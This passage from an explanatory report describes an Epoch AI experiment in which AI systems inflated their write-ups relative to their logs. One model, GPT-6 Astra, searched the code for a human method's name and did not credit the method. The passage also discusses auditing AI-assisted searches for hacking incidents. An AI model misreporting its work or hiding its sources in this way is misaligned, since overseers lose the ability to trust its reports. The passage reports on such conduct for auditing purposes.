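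Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. An auditor can detect the inflation without knowing which it was, by comparing the write-up with the record. Epoch AI could do this because it had kept the logs and the systems' reasoning. A reader with only the write-ups would probably have believed that both systems had succeeded.

Newer models did better but were no more open about their sources. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. It also searched the code it had been given for the method's name, but its write-up did not mention the method.

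The experiment covered one task and a few models, so it cannot show how often AI systems exaggerate. But it is directly relevant to safety claims, because developers also use AI to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic, for instance, relied on Claude to search its transcripts for further hacking incidents. To estimate how many incidents the search had missed, an auditor would need people to read a random sample of all the transcripts.
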